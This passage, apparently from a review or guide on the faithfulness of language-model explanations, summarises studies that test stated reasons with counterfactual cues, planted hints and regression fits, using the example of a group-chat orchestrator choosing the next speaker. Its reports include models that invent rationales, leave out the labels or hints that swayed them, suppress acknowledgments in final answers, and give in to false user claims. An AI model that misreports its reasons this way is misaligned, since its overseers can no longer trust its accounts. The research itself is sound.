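Wu included two comparisons. In the control, the follow-up message used the same wording but named the response the model had actually chosen, which separates the effect of the false statement from the effect of being asked again. In the pressure condition, the message named the right choice but added that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider. Among the 13 models left after Wu excluded two because of a coding error, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time. Most of the models could therefore identify their own choice but dropped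 it when a user objected.

On the calm version of the test, most models did far better than people, but their task was much easier because they could look up their first answer in the conversation. To see how much this helped, Wu reran the test with a first answer that contained only the letter of the chosen response and no justification. Acceptance of false statements rose significantly in four models, including DeepSeek-R1, where it went from 1.5% to 51.7%. It fell in one model, and six models still caught nearly every false statement.

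Wu concludes that detection depends on shallow text matching rather than genuine self-monitoring. That fits the four models whose acceptance rose, but it is too broad to apply to all 15. Some models seem to have reread the two responses and worked out which they would have preferred. Even this would not show that they remembered how they had chosen, since another model could do the same.

Group chats can produce this situation without an experimenter. If AutoGen has fallen back on the next agent in its list, a user who later asks "Why did you choose Ana?" credits the model with a choice that the software made. The chat shows Ana speaking next, so nothing in it contradicts the user. The models in Wu's study also accepted false choices more readily when their original preference was weak, as it probably is in most open turns.

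### A secret choice that the model never made

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) tested a case in which there was no earlier choice to explain. Two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, received ten numbered options and the instruction "Secretly choose one of them. Do not reveal it. Respond only with DONE." The test software inserted the "DONE" and later asked which option the model had chosen. The answers were spread across all ten.

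This follows from how such a model works, because every run had the same text up to "DONE" and therefore the same internal state. That state could not hold a choice of 3 in one run and 7 in another. If it had favoured a single option, the answers would have clustered on that option. The runs can differ only later, when the software draws an answer at random from the probabilities that the model assigns.

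The models reliably followed a secret choice when it was written in the text. When the prompt contained "Your secret choice for this game is index 8", they put about 99.9% of their probability on 8. When the software drew an option and added it to the text, their later answers followed that option about 99% of the time.

Shkolnikov also asked the models why they had chosen their option. They explained whichever option the draw had produced. In a control, the prompt supplied both the choice of index 8 and a reason for it (8 is even-numbered), and the models gave that reason. A model can evidently report a reason that is already in its text, but if there is none, it writes one that suits the choice.

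The control is a good argument for saving an orchestrator's reasoning trace and including it when someone later asks for a reason. The model can then base its answer on the trace, although the trace may leave out what produced the choice.

An orchestrator that draws its answers at random also makes some choices that no reason can fully explain, like the tie-breaks in the murder mystery game. Suppose it gives Ana a 45% chance of the next turn, Ben 35% and Cem 20%, and the draw picks Ana. "Because she has not been heard much" may explain why she had the highest chance, but it does not explain why she got this turn instead of Ben. If the draw had picked Ben, the orchestrator would have written a reason for choosing him.

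### When software draws the action separately

The effect of the draw is usually not visible in the log, because the model writes the reason after the name and makes it fit the name. Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, used a procedure that makes the effect visible. They simulated groups of AI agents, all running on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. The agents met in pairs and decided whether to escalate a security alert to a human or dismiss it, and each gave a one-sentence reason.

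The model wrote its answer and its reason together, but the software chose the action separately. It took the probabilities of the two actions at the point where the answer appeared, adjusted them, and used them to pick an action at random. If the model gave dismissal a probability of 60%, for example, its text would normally argue for dismissal. After the adjustment, the software would dismiss the alert 64% of the time and escalate it the other 36%, even though the argument for dismissal was already written.

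In the condition where agents could see each other's reasons, the drawn action differed from the one the model had argued for in 27.2% of 92,874 decisions. The software then discarded the reason. The model wrote a new reason to fit the drawn action in 11.0% of all decisions, and the reason stayed empty in the other 16.2%.

In 27.2% of cases, the software took a different action from the answer the model had written and argued for, so this figure does not measure how often the model misreported its reasons. It is also not a general rate for this kind of sampling, since the rate was only 3.3% in the condition with hidden reasons. Disagreements are most likely when the probabilities are close to even.

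The rewritten reasons are more worrying because a reader would have seen an action with a fitting reason, without knowing that the same model had just generated a reason for the opposite action. A log may therefore be consistent only because the software removed the inconsistencies. Magistrali and Shani acknowledge that agreement between the original reasons and the remaining actions does not prove faithfulness either.

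An orchestrator built this way might produce a reason for choosing Ana even when the software draws Ben. The developer should log the probabilities, the name drawn, and whether the model wrote the reason before or after the draw. Cem could then learn that he had a 20% chance and wasn't drawn, which is a better answer than a polished reason for choosing Ben.

### What the position of the reason reveals about Ana's turn

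If the log reads "Ana has not been heard much. Next speaker: Ana", the first sentence may have helped to produce the choice. The developer can test this by replacing that sentence with "Ben knows the budget best" and letting the orchestrator continue. If it still picks Ana, the written reason probably didn't determine the choice. If it switches to Ben, the choice does depend on what the orchestrator writes, but an unstated factor, such as Ana's place at the top of the list, may still have led it to write about her.

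If the log reads "Ana, because she has not been heard much", the model gave the reason after choosing Ana, so the reason could not have affected the choice and is only a suggestion about where to look for the cause. Asking for the reason after the choice does change the choices less, at least for models like Qwen and Gemma, whose answers were nearly the same as without explanations. Phi's answers differed a fifth of the time, so a developer would have to check the particular model.

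A reason given in a later call is even weaker evidence. Suppose the orchestrator chose Ana. The developer could edit the transcript so that Ben gets the turn, then ask the orchestrator why it chose Ben. Asking without the edit would be a weaker test, because the orchestrator could correct the mistake just by reading the transcript. If its case for Ben after the edit is as convincing as its case for Ana, it can justify either choice, and the developer still doesn't know why it picked Ana.

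## Changing one cue and checking whether the reason mentions it

To test whether Ana's place at the top of the list mattered, a developer can move her name to the bottom, change nothing else, and run the orchestrator again. If the turn now goes to Ben, the order may have influenced the first choice, and the developer can check whether the orchestrator's reason mentions the order.

The cue here is the list order. A cue is a feature of the input that an experimenter changes to see whether the choice changes. The altered transcript is a counterfactual, a version of the input that differs from the original in a known way. The experimenter records whether the choice changed (influence) and whether the cue appears in the stated reason (mention). If the cue influenced the choice but doesn't appear in the reason, the reason is at least incomplete.

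The studies below applied this test to quiz questions, pairs of texts and loan applications, not to the choice of a next speaker. The ones on models acting as judges are closest to speaker choice, because a judge also picks one of several candidates and writes a reason.

### Where the test comes from

Pepa Atanasova and colleagues introduced a version of this test in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023). They inserted words into the inputs of models that classified short texts and explained their answers. If an inserted word changed the answer but did not appear in the new explanation, they counted the explanation as unfaithful. They found such a word for up to 59.04% of the examples.

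In the same year, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models prompts containing a bias, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The bias changed the models' answers but did not appear in their step-by-step reasoning, as Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026).

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of why reading a model's explanation is not enough to learn what changed its answer. Qwen 2.5 72B read about an older man sweeping the ground while someone else entered a building, and was asked whether the man was outdoors. It put 99.8% of its probability on "the text leaves this open". When the researchers changed "the building" to "the greyish building", it put 93.8% on "yes" and explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. That explanation sounds reasonable but doesn't mention "greyish", so a reader would not suspect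 that adding the word had changed the answer.

### Scoring influence and mention together

If a model is scored on the share of changed choices whose reasons mention the cue, it could get a perfect score by repeating its whole input in every explanation, as Siegel and colleagues point out. For example, if an orchestrator ended every reason with "considering everyone's turns, names and places in the list", its reasons would always mention the order but would not show when the order mattered.

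*The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) proposed measuring the correlation between influence and mention. To score high, a model must mention the cues that changed its answer and leave out those that didn't. The original version measures influence by how far the model's probabilities moved. Siegel and colleagues also use a simpler version that treats both influence and mention as yes or no, so it needs only the model's text.

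Here is an invented example. A developer reruns 100 speaker choices with Ana's name moved from the top of the list to the bottom.

| | Reason mentions order | Reason does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice changed | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Choice stayed the same | 1 | 79 | 80 |
| Total | 3 | 97 | 100 |

For a table like this, the correlation is the product of the two cells where influence and mention agree, minus the product of the two where they disagree, divided by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals:

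(2 × 79 − 18 × 1) / √(20 × 80 × 3 × 97) = 140 / 682 ≈ 0.21

A correlation of 1 would mean that the orchestrator mentioned the order exactly when the order changed its choice, and 0 would mean that its mentions were unrelated to whether the order changed its choice. The correlation was 0.21, so a mention of the order is some evidence that the order mattered. But the orchestrator mentioned the order for only 2 of the 20 changed choices, so the lack of a mention is almost no evidence that the order didn't matter.

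The acknowledgment rate can rise without the correlation rising. Suppose the orchestrator mentioned the order in half of its reasons, whether or not the choice changed. It would then acknowledge the order in 50% of the changed choices, five times as often as before, but the correlation would be 0.

The correlation also depends on how often the cue changes the choice. If the orchestrator mentioned the order at the same two rates but only 20 of 1,000 choices changed, the correlation would fall to about 0.10. A developer should report both figures, along with the number of changed choices.

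When answers rarely change, some scores can be high even if the explanations usually omit the cue. One score in *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) counts a failure only when the answer changes and the explanation omits the cue. In the example above, that score would be 82%, even though the orchestrator left out the order in 18 of 20 changed choices. The paper therefore also reports the mention rate among changed answers.

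Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models and found that larger and more capable ones scored better on every measure. It's not clear that this carries over to speaker choice. They used common-sense questions, and they note that an accurate model probably faces little conflict between a plausible explanation and a faithful one on such tasks. In speaker choice, the faithful reason can sound implausible, such as "because her name was first", and an orchestrator that has learned to give sensible reasons may not mention the list order, however capable it is.

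### Planted hints in reasoning models

Reasoning models write a long trace before answering, so they have more room to mention what influenced them. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic planted hints in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, the trace mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

Young ran a similar test on 12 open reasoning models, using 498 questions and hints that pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference.

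How often models acknowledged a hint depended heavily on its type. They acknowledged 79.4% of the hints that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9% of those that cited a Stanford professor, and 35.5% of those that claimed the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation. Models may be more likely to mention a hint when it looks improper. The order of a participant list looks ordinary, so an orchestrator might seldom mention it.

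Young's rates also depend on what counts as a mention. The main figures come from a model that judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method, which first searched for telltale phrases and passed only unclear cases to other models, gave 97.3% for the professor hints instead of 53.9%. If an orchestrator wrote "Ana is first on the list, but that is irrelevant", the phrase search would count a mention even though the orchestrator denied the influence. A developer needs to decide whether such cases count as mentions before measuring a rate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly double Chen's figure, and the difference may come from more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment or an updated model.

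By a rough keyword count, models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their traces but only 28.6% of the final answers that users see. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, though a final answer may also be too short to cover everything. Either way, an orchestrator's one-sentence rationale resembles the final answer more than the trace, so a developer who saves only that sentence may lose most of the acknowledgments of the hint.

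In one of Young's hints, he reordered the options so that a particular wrong answer always came first, which closely resembles moving Ana's name. This produced only 186 switches in 5,976 runs, far fewer than the written hints did. But these questions had correct answers, which limits how much order can affect a model's choice, and order could matter more on an open turn. Young left this hint out of his comparison of acknowledgment rates because he measured acknowledgment by looking for references to inserted text, and reordering inserts none.

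A model may fail to report a cue even when the cue is part of its own reasoning. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted thoughts such as "I should avoid Lincoln" into models' traces. The insertions reliably changed the answers, but the models almost never disclosed the inserted reasoning when it was extreme, and most disclosed plausible reasoning only some of the time. Shkolnikov's models, by contrast, did repeat a reason that the prompt supplied, perhaps because it was harmless. For a developer who wants to know what an orchestrator's trace contained, reading the trace is more reliable than asking for a summary.

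### Judges that choose and explain

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash judge which of two texts was better, using 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. Each text came with a made-up label. In one experiment, one text was labeled as "written recently (in 2025)" and the other as written "a long time ago (in 1950)". The researchers then swapped the labels and left the texts unchanged.

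GPT-4o picked the first factual answer 72% of the time when it was labelled 2025 and 42% when it was labelled 1950, a shift of 30 percentage points. On the stories, its choices shifted by 16 points. Gemini's shifted by 16 points on the answers and 4 on the stories. Both models also favoured texts labelled as human over texts labelled as written by a language model, by 4 to 6 points on the answers and by 16 points (GPT-4o) and 22 points (Gemini) on the stories. GPT-4o favoured answers labelled as coming from an "expert" over those from an "unknown source" by 18 points.

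None of the reasons mentioned a label. The prompt may be partly responsible. Its instructions were to consider correctness and clarity, and to output the choice first and then a brief explanation of why that response was better, which steers a judge towards the content of the texts. But an orchestrator's prompt often steers the model in a similar way, with instructions to give everyone a chance to speak and then justify the choice.

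*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table shows the story results for two of the labels. A positive shift means the judge favoured the text labelled as new or as the work of an educated author.

| Judge | Shift from date label (points) | Reasons that mention date | Shift from education label (points) | Reasons that mention education |
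|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

Despite the paper's title, some judges did mention the labels, mostly when they compared factual answers. In those comparisons, Gemma mentioned the date in 46% of its reasons and education in 58%, and Qwen3 mentioned them in 57% and 76%. The date still shifted the two models by 37 and 32 points. The other four judges never mentioned the date and mentioned education in at most 7% of their reasons.

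These mentions are a poor guide to which labels affected the judges' choices. On factual answers, 46% of Qwen3's reasons mentioned the author's ethnicity, although that label shifted its choices by only 3 points. None mentioned the author's age, which shifted its choices by 17 points. Gender had little effect on any judge's choices, and no judge's reasons mentioned it.

Both studies report net shifts, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. They also count mentions among all reasons, not just those for changed choices, so we can't calculate the correlation from their figures. A mention rate of zero is unambiguous, but Qwen3's 57% could include many reasons for choices that the date didn't affect.

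Averaged over all labels and judges, the shift was larger on stories (about 23 points) than on factual answers (about 18), yet the reasons mentioned the label less often (about 2% of the time, compared with 10%). Picking the next speaker on an open turn is largely a matter of taste, like picking the better story. If the pattern carries over, a label such as "senior manager" beside a participant's name could affect an orchestrator's choices quite strongly without appearing in its reasons. However, these judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

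*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) examined how labels change the wording of a reason. Five small open models acted as judges, comparing summaries of the same document, usually two paraphrases by one language model. The labels attributed each summary to a language model or to older software, sometimes wrongly. In one condition, the judges first saw swapped labels and then the true ones. Under an ordinary prompt, they changed their verdict 76–85% of the time when the true labels appeared.

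Explanations often changed even when the wrong labels left the verdict unchanged. In these cases, Mistral 7B's wording matched the label about 43% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B's 25–35% of the time, while the rate for the other three models was 10% or lower. The researchers measured matches by the numerical similarity in meaning between the explanations and descriptions of the labels. An explanation could therefore match a label without naming it, so these percentages don't measure how often the models acknowledged the labels.

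They also tried a prompt that made the judge write notes with supporting quotations, lock them, and then score the summaries from the notes alone. With this prompt, only 5–22% of verdicts changed after the true labels appeared. An orchestrator could similarly note how often each person has spoken and which questions remain open, then use only those notes to choose the next speaker. A prompt that only listed criteria such as accuracy and fluency made the judges more susceptible to padded or confident wording than the ordinary prompt did.

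### When the cue is another participant's opinion

Cem mentioned Ana a minute before she got the turn. Suppose he said "Ana should probably weigh in on this", and the orchestrator picks Ben when the developer deletes the remark and reruns the selection. Recent studies of conformity show why the developer needs more reruns before concluding that the orchestrator had followed Cem's suggestion.

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, had five copies of GPT-4o answer difficult multiple-choice questions. On questions where the copies disagreed, each one answered again after seeing the others' answers, and 46.9% of the answers changed. But 37.0% also changed when the copies had to reconsider without seeing the others' answers. Among the answers that stayed the same in that control, 29.3% switched to another copy's answer once the model saw it. Peers did influence the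 answers, but much less than one would infer from the 46.9% alone.

The control needs to be chosen carefully because its wording can affect how often a model changes its answers. On another set of questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when explicitly asked to reconsider. The rates also vary widely between models. On the main set of questions, without any peers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%.

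A remark like Cem's also combines a speaker with a suggestion. Hu and Qu (2026) separated the two in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*. They took questions that six small open models had answered correctly, inserted six lines asserting a wrong answer, and asked again. The models abandoned 57.4% of their correct answers when the lines came from "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on, 66.5% when the lines just read "The answer is B" with no speaker, and 79.4% when the lines came from an expert panel. The models changed only 10.3% of their correct answers after a plain request to double-check, and 19.7% after six neutral lines with no answer.

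The speakers therefore added little unless they were experts. For Cem's remark, the developer could rerun the original transcript, replace the remark with a neutral one of similar length, and move the suggestion into an unsigned note. If the model also chooses Ana with the note, the suggestion probably mattered more than the fact that Cem made it. Following a suggestion would often be reasonable, but then the stated reason, "because she has not been heard much", would leave out an important part of the explanation.

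Hu and Qu also checked whether the models' reasons mentioned the pressure. They asked for a justification after each harmful change, and another model classified 3,578 of these justifications. When the wrong answer was not attributed to anyone, 95.0% of the justifications argued from the content of the question. When it was attributed to numbered people, 86.3% argued from content and 12.1% referred to people or a consensus. With the expert panel, 76.4% argued from content and 22.5% referred to people or a consensus.

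Hu and Qu call the references to people "invented", which fits only the condition without a speaker. In the other two conditions, the prompt did present other people's answers, so 12.1% and 22.5% are probably better read as rough rates of acknowledging peer influence. They are rough because the sorting model did not sort for honest acknowledgments, and Hu and Qu treat this part of the study as exploratory. Hao and colleagues compared the models' answers, not their reasons. So there is only thin evidence that models seldom mention peer influence.

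### Choices that change by themselves

Developers need to rerun the unchanged prompt when testing any cue, not just opinions, because some choices differ between identical runs. Setting a model's temperature to 0, so that it always picks the most probable token, reduces these differences but doesn't eliminate them in practice. Hao and colleagues used this setting, and their five identical copies of GPT-4o still disagreed on 1,048 of 4,900 questions.

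Random variation between reruns affects the mention rate as well as the estimate of influence. Suppose that rerunning the 100 speaker choices with the original list changes 18 of them. The 20 changes after Ana's name moved would then be hardly more than expected by chance, and most of the reasons that left out the order would be accurate in that respect. If the plain rerun changes only 6, the order probably accounts for about 14 of the 20 changes. The 2 reasons that mention it would then cover up to 14% of the choices it affected, instead of 10%.

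The direction of the changes also matters, since random changes should take turns away from Ana about as often as they give her turns. If she lost the turn in 17 of the 20 changed choices and gained it in 3, the list order is a likely cause, because chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 3 times in 1,000. This comparison is called McNemar's test. It can show that the order had an effect overall, but not which of the 17 turns Ana would have lost anyway.

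### Short reasons and missing cues

The mention test may also count incomplete explanations as unfaithful, as Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025). They planted hints in questions for three small models, and at least 80% of the resulting traces were unfaithful by the mention test. But many of those traces passed other tests. For instance, replacing the whole trace with an ellipsis often changed the answer, which shows that the model relied on what it had written.

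They then had the models answer each question many times. If a trace omits a hint only because it is selective, some of the other traces should mention it. For hints from a professor, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned the hint was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B but below 50% for the other two models. For hints in the question's metadata or in a visual pattern, extra attempts made little difference.

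The 90% figure doesn't mean that any single trace is likely to mention the hint. If each trace had only a 13% chance of mentioning it, about 90% of questions would still produce at least one mention in 16 attempts. Cem would see only one reason for the choice of Ana, so the chance per trace is more relevant here.

Brevity is also a weak explanation for leaving out the cues with the largest effects, because even a one-sentence reason should have room for the most important factor. The date label shifted Claude 3 Haiku's choices between stories by 71 points, but the model never mentioned the date in its reasons.

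Zaman and Srivastava argue more convincingly that a cue can affect a decision through the reasoning without being mentioned in it. If Ana's place in the list led the orchestrator to notice her silence, "because she has not been heard much" would describe a real step in the decision. This reason would be better than an invented one, but it would still mislead an organiser who wants to know why Zoe keeps waiting, because it omits the effect of list order.

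Asking for longer reasons may not solve this. When Siegel and colleagues asked for comprehensive explanations instead of concise ones, models mentioned more of the words that had changed their answers, but also more of the words that had not. An orchestrator that lists ten considerations for every choice will probably include the real reason more often, but readers will have a harder time spotting it.

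### Cues that nobody thought to change

The test can only find influences that someone thinks to vary. A developer who reorders the names will learn whether list order matters, but not whether a participant's spelling does. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for such cues. A language model reads about 30 examples of a task and proposes features that might affect the decisions. For each feature, it writes one version of an input with the feature and one without, and the model under test makes a decision for each. The system reports a feature if it shifts decisions in one direction more than chance would, and if the tested model cites it in no more than 30% of the responses where the decision changed.

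The researchers applied this method to hiring, loan and university admission decisions by seven models. They found known effects of gender and ethnicity, as well as some effects that earlier work had not covered, including those of Spanish fluency and the formality of an applicant's writing. In one case, a single sentence about an applicant's religion changed a loan decision by Claude Sonnet 4. The model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable in one version and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. Across 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

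An effect that small would amount to about four choices in the 100 reruns of the planning meeting, too few to distinguish from chance. A developer would need thousands of transcripts to detect it.

The same approach could work for an orchestrator. Given 30 transcripts, a model might well output cues to test, such as a recent mention of a participant by name or a participant's long messages. But these cues would all be features of the input, so the approach would miss causes in the surrounding software, such as AutoGen's fallback to the next agent in the list.

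## Comparing stated reasons with the pattern of many choices

A developer who changes one cue at a time has to guess which cue matters. The developer can instead collect hundreds of choices and look for what they have in common. If an orchestrator often picks whoever is first on the list but always cites that person's silence as the reason, the pattern can reveal the mismatch even if each choice looks sensible on its own.

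There are two ways to compare a language model's stated reasons with the pattern of its choices, and neither needs access to the model's internals. One is to fit a statistical model to many choices and compare the factor it identifies with the factor in the stated reason. The other is to check whether a stated reason helps an observer predict what the language model will choose in a similar case. The studies below covered drugs, medical records, moral dilemmas and other subjects, but not the choice of a next speaker.

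### Working out what drove a choice

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had language models choose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each option had four attributes (for drugs, efficacy, adherence, safety and durability) rated low, medium or high. Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute, so every choice involved a trade-off. The model had to pick the option that would best serve a goal, such as patients' health over five years, and then name the single most important attribute for that choice, in an answer that could be as short as "A. Safety."

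They tested four models in two settings each, one with little or no reasoning before the answer and one with more. For every theme and setting, they fitted a logistic regression to the model's choices on 400 problems. A logistic regression turns a weighted sum into a probability. Here the sum was:

log-odds of choosing A = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄

Each d is the number of levels by which option A is ahead on an attribute, from −2 to 2. Each β is a weight, fitted so that the formula matches the model's choices as closely as possible. β₀ represents any general preference for option A. Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance, and positive log-odds mean the model is more likely to choose A.

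An attribute's contribution to a choice is its weight times the difference between the options on that attribute. The driver is the attribute that contributes most towards the option the regression predicts. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.0 and safety 0.6, and the two drugs differ only on these attributes. If drug A is one level better on efficacy and drug B is two levels better on safety, efficacy contributes 1.0 towards A and safety contributes 1.2 towards B. The regression gives A a 45% chance and predicts B, with safety as the driver, although efficacy has the larger weight. The driver can therefore differ from one choice to the next even if the model's priorities stay the same.

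Each model answered 100 new problems in four versions each, three times per version. The regressions predicted 80.4% of these choices. A rule that gave all four attributes equal weight predicted only 69.2%, so the models seemed to weight the attributes unequally. But the attribute they named matched the driver only 61.0% of the time. The table shows the match rate for each model, with less reasoning on the left of the arrow and more on the right.

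| Model | Drugs | Policy | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 66.5% → 72.2% | 80.4% → 85.2% | 61.7% → 77.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 51.1% → 60.3% | 55.4% → 75.0% | 36.8% → 55.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.2% → 63.3% | 70.3% → 78.9% | 59.4% → 64.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 52.8% → 42.0% | 66.3% → 45.8% | 49.7% → 42.9% |

For the first three models, more reasoning was associated with a better match between stated reasons and the pattern of choices in every theme. For Ministral, it was associated with a worse match, but its reasoning setting used a separate version of the model, and the regression also predicted that version's choices less well.

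### How much of the mismatch is the model's fault

The 39% mismatch rate does not show that the models misreported that many of their choices, because by a rough calculation about half of the mismatches come from errors in the regression. In the 19.6% of cases where the regression predicts the wrong option, its driver is an attribute that favours the option the model rejected, so a sensible reason for the model's actual choice cannot match it. Where the regression predicted the choice correctly, the named attribute matched the driver about 76% of the time.

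That 76% is also weaker evidence than it seems. If the levels were drawn evenly, the chosen option would often be better on only one or two attributes, and a model that named one of those at random would match the driver about two-thirds of the time. The 76% also averages over very different results, from models that usually named the driver and models that usually did not. GPT-5-nano in its low-reasoning setting matched the driver on about 43% of correctly predicted software choices, well below the random rate, while GPT-5-mini with more reasoning reached about 96% on policy.

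Close calls, in which two attributes mattered almost equally, explain some of the remaining mismatches. Freedman and Toni repeated the comparison using the driver of the option the model chose, and sorted the choices by the gap between the two largest contributions. The named attribute differed from the driver 42.0% of the time in the quarter with the smallest gaps, compared with 11.0% in the quarter with the largest. Naming the second attribute in a close call is hardly a false report. Open turns in a meeting probably produce many close calls, so an orchestrator's reasons might match its drivers poorly without being seriously misleading.

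In a control, the researchers replaced durability with an attribute that should be irrelevant to patients' health, either the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border. The models named it in at most 0.3% of cases, and the regression identified it as the driver in 1.1–1.6%. This shows that the models didn't name attributes arbitrarily, but because these two hardly affected their choices, we still don't know whether a model would name an irrelevant factor that did. List order could be such a factor for an orchestrator.

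### Checking the driver by removing it

The regression only summarizes past choices, so it could be wrong when it disagrees with the model's stated reason. Freedman and Toni therefore took 314 cases in which the attribute the model named differed from the one that drove the choice according to the regression, and removed each of the two attributes from the prompt in turn. Removing the regression's attribute changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, and removing the named attribute changed it in 36.0%. When they instead kept the attribute but set it to "medium" for both options, the figures were 59.6% and 30.6%.

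The driver was usually the better guide to what the choice depended on, but removing it left the choice unchanged in about 40% of cases, so it is not the ground truth. The named attribute was often a real influence too, so a stated reason such as "safety" may fairly describe something that mattered even if it wasn't what mattered most.

The result doesn't seem to depend on the form of the regression. Two more flexible versions, which allowed a two-level advantage to count for more or less than twice as much as a one-level advantage, usually gave the same driver, and the named attribute still matched the driver between 60% and 61% of the time. A separate test used plans to protect a hospital from cyberattacks, described by six attributes. The regression predicted 84.7% of GPT-5-mini's choices and 89.0% of Qwen3-14B's, and the named attribute matched the driver 64.4% of the time for GPT-5-mini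 and 56.0% for Qwen3-14B.

In a separate call, the same model scored how decisive each difference between the two options was, without making a choice or seeing the one it had made. The highest-scoring attribute matched the driver 61.3% of the time, almost exactly as often as the attribute the model had named along with its choice. Having just made the choice apparently gave the models no overall advantage in identifying what drove it. They may have been naming attributes that generally ought to matter in such a decision, which are often the ones that did matter.

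### A driver for Ana's turn

The same method would work for an orchestrator, with features of each participant in place of the attributes. *Speak for Me* (2026) describes an assistant that takes part in meetings, and its published prompt includes some realistic features. When a speaker addresses nobody in particular, a language model ranks the participants, giving each a score and then a rationale. The model must exclude the person who has just spoken and rank people with three or more contributions above those with fewer, so Ana's silence would count against her. It must use expertise to break ties.

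With three candidates instead of two, the regression gives each person a score, and the scores determine the probabilities. A person's chance of getting the turn is e raised to their score, divided by the sum of the same quantity for everyone. Suppose a developer fits such a regression to several hundred choices by an orchestrator and gets this invented formula:

score = 0.1 × turns since last speaking + 0.9 if first on the list

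Later in the planning meeting, Ana has waited 2 turns, Ben 6 and Cem 3.

| Participant | Turns since last speaking | First on the list | Score | Chance of getting the turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | Yes | 1.1 | 0.49 |
| Ben | 6 | No | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Cem | 3 | No | 0.3 | 0.22 |

Ana is the most likely choice even though she has waited the least. Her wait puts her 0.4 behind Ben and 0.1 behind Cem, but being first in the list puts her 0.9 ahead of both. Without that bonus, her chance would fall to 0.28 and Ben would be the most likely choice, at 0.41. So if the orchestrator says it picked Ana "because she has not been heard much", it misstates what made her the most likely choice.

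The same orchestrator might give the same reason on another turn and be right. In this formula, being first in the list counts as much as nine turns of waiting. If Ana had waited 12 turns, Ben 1 and Cem 2, her wait would put her at least 1.0 ahead of the others, slightly more than her place in the list does. "Because she has not been heard much" would then match the driver. A developer should therefore compare the reason with the driver on each turn, not just with the largest weight in the formula.

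For the comparison, the developer has to assign each written reason to one of the features. Freedman and Toni avoided this step by making the models choose from a list of attributes. An orchestrator's free-text reasons would need coding, much as Spitale and colleagues coded their 610 explanations, and a reason like "to keep the discussion moving" might not match any feature.

### Features that move together

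The largest practical problem is that features of a real meeting are often correlated. If Ana is always first on the list of participants, "first on the list" and "is Ana" are the same feature. The 0.9 in the formula could then reflect her position, her job title or anything else about her that stays constant. Shuffling the list before each choice would separate the effect of her position from the effects of her other features.

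People who have waited a long time have usually also made few contributions. If the developer includes both features, the regression may not separate their effects, and could split the weight between them almost arbitrarily. A few more transcripts might then change the driver from one to the other while the predictions stay almost the same. For some purposes, the developer could combine the two into a single feature called "quietness". To separate them, the developer would need transcripts in which they differ, such as one where somebody has spoken often but not recently. Freedman and Toni had less of this problem because they built their own options and could vary the attributes separately.

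The regression also cannot show the effect of a factor that the developer left out. Whether someone has something useful to say about the budget is hard to express as a number, but it may matter more than waiting time. If Ana tends to be both first on the list and well informed about the topic, leaving out her knowledge would make list order look more important than it is.

Strict rules cause a different kind of error, because a weighted sum can only approximate them. In *Speak for Me*, the person who has just spoken cannot get the next turn, however high their score would otherwise be. The developer should remove that person from the candidates before fitting the regression.

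A good way to check the regression is to have it predict choices in transcripts the developer didn't use to fit it. It should at least predict better than simple rules such as "the person who has waited longest" or "the first name on the list". If it doesn't, the developer shouldn't treat its drivers as evidence that the orchestrator's stated reasons are false.

### Whether a reason helps predict a similar choice

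Fitting a regression requires the developer to list the relevant features in advance. The second method starts from the stated reason and tests whether it helps an observer predict the orchestrator's choices. If "because she has not been heard much" describes how the orchestrator decides, an observer who reads it should guess more accurately who will get the turn in a similar meeting. Researchers call this simulatability, which *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines as how well someone can predict a model's outputs when given its explanations.

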